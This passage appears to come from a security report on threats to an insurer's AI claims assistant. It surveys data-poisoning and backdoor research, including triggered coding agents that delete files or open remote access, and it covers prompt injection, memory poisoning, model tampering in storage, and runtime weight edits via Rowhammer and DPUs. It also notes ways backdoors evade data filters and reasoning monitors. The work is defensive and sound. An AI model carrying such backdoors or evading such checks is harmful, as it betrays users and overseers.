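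An attacker with access to fine-tuning data needs fewer examples than one who has to plant them on the web. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service.

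Later studies support the general pattern but differ on how many poisoned examples an attack needs. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent use its software tools in hidden ways. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concerns small add-on files of weights, 23 poisoned examples worked reliably on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer did on a 7-billion-parameter one. The insurer therefore cannot pick a safe number and can only assume that a few dozen poisoned examples might be enough for some purposes.

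The larger model needed fewer examples, which fits the results of an earlier and broader comparison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were harmful. Larger models generally became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on one dataset and picked up more political bias from another. A third dataset taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models also tended to learn this behavior more readily, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

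Google's Gemma 2 family went against the trend, as its larger versions were harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually weak. Without this family, the trend for insecure code also became significant after the first round of training. The largest commercial models are far bigger than the 13-billion-parameter limit of the pretraining experiments, so these findings do not show how poisoning would affect them. But the findings give no reason to expect that size alone will protect those models.

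### Why inspecting the data may not be enough

Suppose a training collection holds 250 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Staff pick 100,000 at random and read them all. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being poisoned, so the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

They would have to read about 3 million documents for a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and they would also have to recognise it. The insurer is in a better position with its own data. If 50 of its 20,000 old claims are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Careful reading by experienced handlers is therefore worthwhile for fine-tuning data, but it is of little use for a base model's web text.

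Automatic filters can check every training example. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend using programs to look for statistically unusual examples before each training run, and these work well against crude poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd word. Both filters, one comparing word frequencies and the other using a language model as a judge, caught every poisoned example.

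They then built a dataset that the same kinds of filter could not clean. They told one model, the teacher, to feel warmly towards a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom while answering 52,000 general-purpose prompts as briefly as possible. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers, such as a temperature conversion or a sentence turned into the passive voice, looked like training data for short answers. Other models, including models from different companies, still took on the teacher's preference when fine-tuned on them.

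The filters, including a judge that knew the subject and how the attack worked, caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged clean ones at about the same rate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of test questions when only a random tenth of the data were removed, and in 66% after the informed judge filtered the data. Having another model rewrite every answer lowered this to 44%, but models trained on clean data stayed near zero. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between subjects and subtle habits of wording, but they have not identified which features transmit the preference.

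Someone who can only post material on the web is unlikely to succeed with Phantom Transfer. In most of the experiments every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, probably because a preference without a trigger has to compete with the clean examples. But a dishonest supplier could poison a whole dataset before selling it. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which half the data was clean, and filtering did not stop that either.

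Inductive backdoors are a related threat in which the training examples do not show the unwanted behaviour, but the model generalises to it from material that may look harmless. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two datasets from a 2025 paper on these backdoors by Betley and colleagues. One contained facts about Hitler, which led a model to adopt his persona, and the other concerned Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter tuned to the attack caught all of the first dataset and none of the second. A language model that knew about the attack caught all of both. Filters can therefore stop some of these attacks if the defender knows what to look for, but real defenders usually do not.

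An attacker can also get poisoned data past a provider's checks by mixing it with harmless data. When Bowen and colleagues submitted a set of reworded harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the service rejected it, but it accepted the same kind of material when it made up 2% of a mostly harmless dataset. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests, down from 94%. The customer was the attacker here, but an intruder using the insurer's account could do the same.

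Filtering is still worthwhile because it makes attackers work harder and removes the poison that is easiest to make. It works best alongside controls on where data comes from and tests of the finished model. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and having a person approve risky ones. Even if the poison is well hidden, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, which a monitor can look for.

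### Planted text in the context

An attacker can also manipulate a model after training by writing text that it will read, which is called prompt injection. Before the claims assistant answers, software joins all of its context data into one long text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and the model processes every part with the same weights. An instruction in a claimant's letter can therefore steer the answer much as the insurer's own instructions do.

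Planted text can manipulate an assistant without containing instructions. A forged price list in the policy files can lead the assistant to approve an inflated repair bill because it uses the list as intended. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect the forgery.

The search program that fetches such documents usually turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and picks the closest passages. A poisoned document therefore has to get into the store, be picked for the right question and change the model's answer. One may be enough, because even a million sound documents on other subjects do not compete with it for selection. Good documents on the same subject help, because they might rank higher than the false one or at least contradict it.

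Planted text can stay in use for longer if the assistant stores it in memory. If the assistant reads a letter claiming that head office has approved all of this customer's repairs, it may save the claim as a note. When it retrieves the note months later without the letter, a handler may mistake the note for the insurer's own record. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers planted backdoors in an agent's long-term memory or document store without altering its training.

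Context and training attacks can also work together. When Hu and colleagues tested the rare-string trigger, they placed the string in material such as support tickets and chat messages. Models with the backdoor sometimes ran the harmful command after reading this material, but clean models never did. Because a document that is harmless to one model can be dangerous to another, the insurer should test its incoming documents again when it changes models.

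Deleting the planted text and its copies in the search index stops it from affecting future answers, but the insurer still has to review payments and messages sent while the text was in place. If the insurer has fine-tuned a model on saved conversations, deletion is not enough, because the model has been trained on the planted text.

Limiting who can write to the policy files keeps outsiders from planting documents there, but it does not help with claimants' letters, which an insurer has to accept from strangers. The insurer can label those letters as untrusted, stop the assistant from saving them as permanent notes, and give the assistant no power to make payments. The handler who approves the draft also needs to look at the original letter, since a draft based on a forged estimate may seem fine.

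## Altering a model in storage or in the supply chain

An intruder who can replace the insurer's stored model does not need to get anything past a data filter or a claims handler. Even with clean training data and honest customers, the insurer may be running a model designed to benefit someone else.

### What a stored model consists of

A model is usually stored as a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space, but anyone with a text editor can change some of the other files.

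| Part | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Alter any behaviour, or only the behaviour after a trigger |
| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and often sets defaults, such as how much randomness to use in choosing words | A wrong structure usually stops the model from loading; more randomness makes answers less reliable |
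| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens, gives each a number, and turns the model's output numbers back into text | Swapping the entries for "approve" and "reject" makes the software print one where the model chose the other |
| Chat template | Joins instructions, questions and documents into one text, with markers between them | Add a hidden instruction to every conversation |
| Program code (some models only) | Carries out steps that standard software does not support | Run the attacker's commands on the machine that loads the model |

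A hidden instruction in the chat template works much like prompt injection, but the attacker does not have to send the insurer a document. It affects every claim, and deleting suspicious letters does not remove it. A check that covers only the weights would miss it.

### Files that run code and files that behave badly

Loading a malicious model file may run an attacker's program. Other malicious files load safely but contain a model that behaves badly. Checks for one problem generally do not find the other.

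Loading a model can run code because some file formats store instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a common format in the programming language Python, rebuilds a saved object by following steps recorded in the file, and an attacker can add steps. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Malicious uploads exploiting the same weakness still appeared there in early 2025, despite new protections. These figures count only what researchers happened to find and are too old to show how common such uploads are now.

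Updating the software does not always help. Keras, a library for building models, lets developers add their own code to a model. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that addresses this danger, but Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still loads files from older versions in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker can supply an old-style file. The insurer can avoid most of this danger by accepting only formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels, such as safetensors, and by opening unfamiliar models on an isolated machine first.

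A safe file format does not prevent bad behaviour in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate threat, in which the model has in effect learned a conditional instruction and the file contains no malicious code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* gives an example. Its test models repaired security flaws correctly in code from ordinary projects, but when the code came from the Linux operating system, they also inserted one extra line. The line only printed a message, but it could have done something worse. The models recognised Linux from file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word for an inspector to search for.

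A model that behaves well in testing can change when operators prepare it for use. They often round its weights, for instance from 32 bits to 8, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. Smith and Ingram cite studies in which attackers exploited this rounding so that compressing the model triggered bad behaviour. The insurer therefore needs to test the compressed version it will serve as well as the original it downloaded.

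### From a stolen credential to a replaced model

Suppose the insurer's training job runs under a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. The job only needs to save files in one folder, but the engineer who set it up let it write to every bucket because that was quicker. An intruder who steals the account's credential can find the approved model and replace it with a tampered version under the same name. Machines already serving the model keep the old weights in memory, so the tampered version takes effect only when a machine next loads the file, perhaps after a restart or when the service adds machines to meet demand.

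Nobody has to approve the replacement, because the registry entry still points to the same place. Hawkins demonstrated this on SageMaker with a credential that could write to storage but only read from SageMaker. The replacement was a pickle file that opened a command line on the serving machine for the attacker once someone deployed the model. Hawkins describes a similar attack on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building models, in which the attacker first gets an access token by tricking a data scientist. Hawkins calls both attacks "model poisoning", although neither involves training data.

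An insurer could carefully restrict who may approve models and still leave the underlying storage bucket open to tampering. An intruder with wider rights could instead register and approve a new version, and automatic deployment would then release it. However, someone might notice the unexpected version in the registry.

An attack can also begin in the code that produces the model. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the attacker uses a stolen token to change a file in the company's code repository. Automated software then fetches the changed file and runs it on the training machine. That machine often holds credentials for other parts of the system, so an attacker who controls it may also gain access to the registry.

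*Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes three more cases in which a single credential gave access to models or data. Hawkins and Thompson acted as an intruder who already had valid credentials. On Azure Machine Learning, they used a data scientist's token to download the models available to that person. On Google's Vertex AI, they did the same with a token from an engineer's workstation. On BigML, a key left in a public code repository gave access to private datasets. All three cases ended in theft, but the white paper also covers the poisoning of training data on such platforms. Hawkins and Thompson also found few publicly available rules for detecting misuse, which matters because an intruder with a valid credential looks much like the employee who owns it.

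Attackers can collect credentials on a large scale by tampering with software that AI developers install. On November 17, 2026, someone published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It copied passwords and keys, including credential files for Azure and Hugging Face, and sent them to the attacker, while the toolkit kept working normally. The toolkit had about 193,000 downloads a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many people installed the malicious versions.

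The code also asked cloud services to issue new access tokens, though the security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any did. If they had, changing every stored password would not have cancelled those tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advises developers to install packages from an internal store of approved versions, delete build machines after each job and let credentials expire within an hour. These measures would also protect a model registry, since an expired credential cannot be used to overwrite a file.

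### Trusting a name or a supplier

Developers usually download a model from a public repository using the names of the owner and the model. If the owner closes its account and the repository lets a stranger register the same name, an old script may download whatever the stranger uploads. The script still works, so nobody has a reason to check it. Developers can prevent this by requesting an exact version by its fingerprint or by keeping an internal copy.

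Attackers have used the same confusion over names with software packages. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to Python's public package index. PyTorch, a popular library for training models, depended on a genuine package of that name from its own index. Smith and Ingram explain that, under a common setting, the installer gave priority to the public index and so fetched the false package. The false package then collected system information and files from users' home directories. The attacker did not need access to any PyTorch account.

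Even the right model from the right supplier can have a backdoor, and fine-tuning on the insurer's clean claims may not remove it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports on MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the length of the input triggers the backdoor. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. In one demonstration, once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to an outsider in 75% of trials. A claims conversation could grow past such a limit without anyone typing anything unusual.

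### Coding agents with a backdoor

A program called the harness carries out a coding agent's commands on the user's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of these researchers also worked on a study from Microsoft and Northeastern University that measured how well a poisoned checkpoint does this.

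In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) acted as a supplier who fine-tunes an open model, hides a backdoor in it and publishes the result. They used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, and trained them on about 2,400 recordings of a larger Qwen model solving coding tasks. In the poisoned recordings, the agent read something containing a keyword while working and then issued a harmful command. Each poisoned recording had a matching one without the keyword or the command, which taught the model to respond to the keyword and not to its surroundings.

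The researchers tested three commands. One deleted the user's working files, another sent the attacker every command the user typed afterward, and the third opened the computer to remote control. On tasks similar to those in training, the attacks succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials. On five open-source projects that the models had not trained on, the success rate rose with the share of poisoned recordings, from 33% to 63% with one for every four clean recordings to between 84% and 95% with one for every two. Without the keyword, the models almost never issued these commands.

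These shares of poison are much larger than in the pretraining attacks that planted a few hundred documents on the web, but a supplier who controls the whole training run doesn't need to limit the amount. The share also understates how much clean material helped, because the matching recordings were clean too. Counting them, a quarter of the total was poisoned at the higher rate.

The poisoned models wrote out their reasoning before acting, and the researchers had included remarks in that reasoning that acknowledged the keyword. When they left these remarks out, success on the unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack. But Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless, so reading it is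 not a dependable defence.

Implanting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding, which could have exposed it. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The smaller model's score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% with the backdoor, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training, and the backdoor kept working. A customer comparing scores would have preferred the compromised model to the original, though the comparison is a little unfair because the original had not received the extra training.

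The larger model recovered much less. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults, had fallen from 54.3% to 47.4% and ended at 47.3%. Syros and colleagues say that most or all of the loss was recovered, but for this model that is true only if one leaves out tasks that ran out of time. Customers would surely count those tasks if their agents kept running out of time.

A backdoor trained with recordings from one harness also worked in others, though less often. The recordings came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, where the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, it succeeded in 37% and 63%. The researchers also deliberately tied the attack to one harness by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offered. It then succeeded in 63% and 95% of trials when the tool was available and never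 when it was missing. An insurer that tests a model in a simplified set-up could easily remove the condition that activates the backdoor.

The study covers only two small models from one family and a fixed keyword, which someone still has to place where the agent will read it. It did not test the backdoor against detection tools. Even so, it illustrates what an intruder could prepare at leisure and then save over an approved model.

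### Crude edits, swapped models and small changes

Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main threat to a model's integrity. They consider direct changes to the weights a lesser threat, because crude damage such as added noise raises the model's error above the level recorded during training. They worry more about a swapped model, which an attacker can train to perform normally. Their argument is sound for crude damage, but an attacker can also edit weights carefully.

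In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated such an edit, called Lazarus, which requires no retraining. A neuron is a small unit within a model that combines its inputs using a set of weights, and some neurons are almost never active. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten of these was enough to plant a short command. A changed neuron can detect the trigger and force the model to output one particular token, and a chain of neurons can output a whole command.

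TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test in which a researcher changed ten neurons in an agent model with 8 billion parameters. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent told the computer to download and run an outside program. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model of this size, the share of the model that changed was

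10 × 12,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000015, or 0.0015%

Because these neurons do almost nothing on ordinary text, this edit should hardly change the model's recorded error, so the error curve that reveals added noise would probably not show it.

Comparing a model directly with its original weights would reveal the implanted neuron. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas an implanted neuron makes a large change in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before use, and found that advanced AI agents can pick out the suspicious changes. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft published no detection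 rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that auditors could catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them. Microsoft has not seen Lazarus used in a real attack.

Fine-tuned adapters are a harder test of Banerjee and Aarne's argument. An adapter is a small extra file that changes a model without touching its original weights. For a table of weights W, the software uses

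new W = W + scale × B × A

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With B and A each 16 numbers wide on their narrow side, as in the *Kerkoporta* experiments, they contain only 128,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. Multiplied together, they can still change every number in W.

An intruder who replaces the insurer's adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so comparing the base weights with an old checkpoint will not reveal the swap. Looking for a few large changes is also unlikely to help, because a backdoor trained into an adapter should spread its changes widely, as legitimate fine-tuning does. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors into adapters. Comparison with recorded test scores would have exposed the larger of their two models, which stayed about seven points below its original on SWE-bench Verified,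 but not the smaller one on the terminal tasks. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes another method that may help with adapters, which is to search a suspect model for poisoned examples it has memorised. The researchers tested this method on several models, including some they had trained through adapters.

For the insurer, a careful edit, a swapped model and a replaced adapter all require an unauthorised write to storage. Checking every file, including the adapter and the chat template, against a fingerprint recorded at approval would reveal any of these changes, provided the intruder cannot also change the recorded fingerprints. Banerjee and Aarne are therefore right to recommend this defence, although their reason for worrying less about edited weights does not apply to careful edits. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, fingerprints, signatures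 and records of origin do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

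## Altering a model while it runs

A fingerprint check covers the stored model file, but the claims assistant runs from a copy in the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The insurer's software can check the file when it loads the weights and refuse any file that does not match. The serving machine may then run for weeks without opening the file again. If someone changes the copy in memory during that time, the stored file will still match its fingerprint, so checking it again will not reveal the change.

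Security specialists call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The insurer could narrow the gap by also hashing the weights in memory every few minutes. It would need a separate reference fingerprint for the weights in memory, because serving software often compresses or rearranges weights as it loads them. Even then, an attacker could make a change and undo it between two checks, and an attacker who controls the whole machine could falsify the result.

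Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, exploited this gap in a laboratory test. A malicious piece of Python code rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupted its answers. It used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique that researchers originally developed to change single facts in a language model. For a table of weights W, ROME computes

new W = W + u × v

where u is a single column of numbers and v is a single row. This is the adapter formula with B and A made as narrow as possible. When the table processes an input, the edit adds u multiplied by one number, which is large if the input resembles v and close to zero if it does not. An attacker could choose v to match the pattern that arises inside the model when it reads about one particular repair garage, and u to push the answer towards approval. Claims from other garages would get almost the same answers as before.

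Such code could reach the insurer inside a software package, the way the malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework reached developers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that ordinary security tools miss the change because they monitor the main processor and not the GPU. Both work for Stealthium, which sells a GPU monitoring tool, so they have a commercial interest in the claim.

The attacker in this test already had code running alongside the model. Researchers have studied Rowhammer, a way of disturbing memory, since 2014. It can let one program change another program's data without having permission to access it.

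### How Rowhammer flips a bit

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and their charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row dozens of times a second. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value. That row may hold somebody else's data. Memory access rules do not normally stop the program, because it reads only its own data.

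Newer memory chips track which rows programs open unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. They can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have learned to overload this defence.

Most bits in a model matter very little, but a few matter enormously. A common 16-bit format splits each weight into one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F:

value = ±2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

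The weight 0.5 has an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary) and a fraction of 0. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which nobody would notice. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it from 01110 to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. A model multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the products, so one weight this large can outweigh thousands of normal ones, and later parts of the model then work from the wrong total.

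### From a damaged model to control of the machine

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. Their team at the University of Toronto used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They produced eight flips in four banks (sections that work independently) of the card's GDDR6 memory.

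A single targeted bit flip cut the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve on a test with 1,000 categories.

The attack assumes that the provider lets several customers take turns on one card and that error correction, a feature that repairs flipped bits, is off. The attacker rents time on the card, finds weak cells in their own share of the memory, and then gets the victim's weights stored in those cells. NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended turning error correction on. On the A6000, this can slow a model by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer NVIDIA cards with error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

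In GPUHammer, the attacker could damage a neighbour's model but had little control over the result. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more control by using the same kind of bit flip on the card's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. The attacker corrupts an entry in their own page table so that it points to another page table. They can then rewrite that table's entries to read or change anything in the card's memory.

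The team used this access to cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights. They altered one decision point in an NVIDIA software library that carries out the models' calculations. The library's code was also in GPU memory, so the change affected every model that used it. Hashing the weights in memory, as the insurer might do, would not have revealed this attack.

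The researchers then moved from the graphics card to its host computer. The card is allowed to write to certain data in the host's main memory, and NVIDIA's driver, the software that manages the card, trusts that data. By corrupting it, the researchers gained full administrator rights, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory an attached device can reach. An intruder with administrator rights could replace stored models and change serving settings, as well as alter the copy in memory.

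The GPUBreach experiments also used an A6000 with error correction off. This is realistic for some customers, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with it off by default. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. In 2026, a separate team from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech took over host machines in a similar way, though only with the IOMMU off. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the team believed error correction could only slow such attacks, though at that point nobody had defeated it on a graphics card.

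### What error correction can and cannot repair

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each block of data. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred in *GPUThor* that NVIDIA's workstation cards use 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and in a scheme of this kind any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits.

If one bit flips, the block differs from the correct combination by one bit and from any other valid combination by at least three, so the hardware can restore it. If two bits flip, the block may be equally close to several valid combinations, and the hardware can only report an error. If three flip, the block may be one bit away from a valid but wrong combination. The hardware then flips a fourth bit to reach that combination and records a successful correction.

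Earlier attacks flipped too few bits for two or three flips to fall in one block. GPUThor concentrates its hammering much more heavily on the rows next to the target. The Toronto team compared it with their 2025 method on four NVIDIA Ampere cards, testing four banks per card for one day each. The table shows the results with error correction off.

| Card | Flips, 2025 method | Flips, GPUThor | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
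|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

In total, 387 blocks had two flips, which error correction would have detected but not repaired, and two blocks had three. Host takeover from an A6000 with error correction off took 1.1 minutes, down from 21.9 hours with the older method.

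The researchers could turn on error correction only for the A6000, which was in their own laboratory, because the company renting them the other three cards did not allow it. With error correction on, they caused 94 errors that the A6000 could not repair and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected, which left the data wrong while the card kept running normally.

Each of the 94 detected errors stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The errors came about once an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attack at this rate would make a cloud machine unavailable 22.7% of the time, if each recovery takes 18 minutes. In this case, claims handlers would keep losing the service, but the insurer's model would not give wrong answers.

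The team also took over the host with error correction on. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, some detected errors also worked, because the card kept using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes. The experiment assumed that the attacker had sole use of the machine, so it did not show one tenant attacking another.

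The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with error correction on, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000. The A5000 would probably be easier to take over because it had many more double and triple bit flips, but this is an inference from tests with error correction off.

### Which hardware is at risk

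Most of the large chips that data centres buy for AI use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. The Toronto team has found no bit flips in HBM, either on an A100 in 2025 or when it tried GPUThor on an A30. GPUThor also failed on several other cards with GDDR6 or GDDR6X, so the type of memory alone does not determine whether the attack works.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless argue that the A100 and later server chips are not safe in principle. These chips can confine a detected error to the program that suffered it, but they still rely on error correction that three flips can defeat. The Next Web treats the A100 as an open question for this reason. The argument is sound, but it assumes triple flips, which no published attack has produced on that hardware. On present evidence, an insurer whose provider runs its model on HBM chips faces less risk from Rowhammer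 than one that rents a cheap workstation card.

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA advises turning on both error correction and the IOMMU, checking that the IOMMU works, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. It also recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance. NVIDIA no longer presents error correction as sufficient by itself, and a new driver cannot fully fix the hardware.

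Watching for corrected errors should expose a careless attacker, because hammering produces a burst of them. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Refusing to share a card with other tenants is a stronger defense against their attacks, but it costs more and does not protect a machine on which the insurer itself runs untrusted code.

### Rewriting weights from the server's other computers

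A data-centre server contains more than one computer. A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking, encryption and some security work for the main processor. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators inspect and repair the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Some of these parts can read and write the server's main memory without going through its operating system. MITRE's *TID-107*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, calls the abuse of this ability a direct memory access attack. The attack is most dangerous when there are few limits on which memory the part can reach.

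Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes what such access could do to a model. Eclypsium, which sells protection for hardware and its built-in software, ran the demonstration in partnership with NVIDIA, on NVIDIA equipment. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on the compromised hardware generated advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

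The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings on the server must be off. A customer of a well-run cloud should not have access to that network, but an insider at the provider or an intruder who has already broken into the provider's systems might.

Security researchers have shown that these small computers can be weak points. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 flaws in BMC software and built working attacks for nine. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium bypassed the check meant to stop NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU from starting unapproved software. They could then attack the host's memory from the DPU.

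Lyakhov and Michael attacked the host from the DPU, so their result does not contradict NVIDIA's advertised claim that attackers cannot tamper with the security functions on its BlueField DPUs. That claim is about an intruder who has taken over the host and wants to disable the DPU. Separating the two computers protects the DPU from the host, but protecting the host also requires limits on what the DPU may do to the host's memory.

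An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist, but says their effect depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the method "a pretty general attack path" and said solutions have to begin deeper in the hardware and software.

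These assessments are compatible. The method of gaining access to memory is old, and an attacker who can write to a server's memory has always been able to do serious harm. Eclypsium showed that such an attacker can make a model give a dangerous answer on a chosen subject while the model keeps working. The insurer cannot inspect the provider's DPUs or management network, so it depends on the provider to enable the protections.

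### Random damage and chosen answers

Rowhammer bit flips are better suited to sabotage than to deception. The attacker can only flip weak memory cells, and a large change to one weight tends to make the model's answers worse generally. If the claims assistant starts writing nonsense, its handlers will stop using it. A change such as a ROME edit is better suited to deception, but the attacker has to read a whole table of weights, work out the edit and write the new values back. If the edit succeeds, most claims still look normal, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

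The Toronto team has shown that one user of a shared card can reduce the accuracy of another user's model, but not that an attacker can make the model give a chosen false answer. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite work in which bit flips in the weights of a model on the same card jailbroke it, so that it answered requests it should have refused. This gives the attacker a change they want, but a much less precise one than altering the advice on chest pain. The GPUHammer paper also cites earlier studies that used bit flips to plant backdoors, but these came before anyone had achieved flips on a separate graphics card.

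Eclypsium made a model give chosen answers from inside the provider's infrastructure, and Stojaczyk and Tinoco did so with code running beside the model. Another tenant might be able to do the same with GPUBreach, which lets an attacker read and write a neighbour's weights. The GPUBreach team used that access to break the models' calculations, not to edit a fact. There is no obvious technical barrier to using it to edit facts on a shared GDDR6 card without error correction, but this is a prediction rather than a result.

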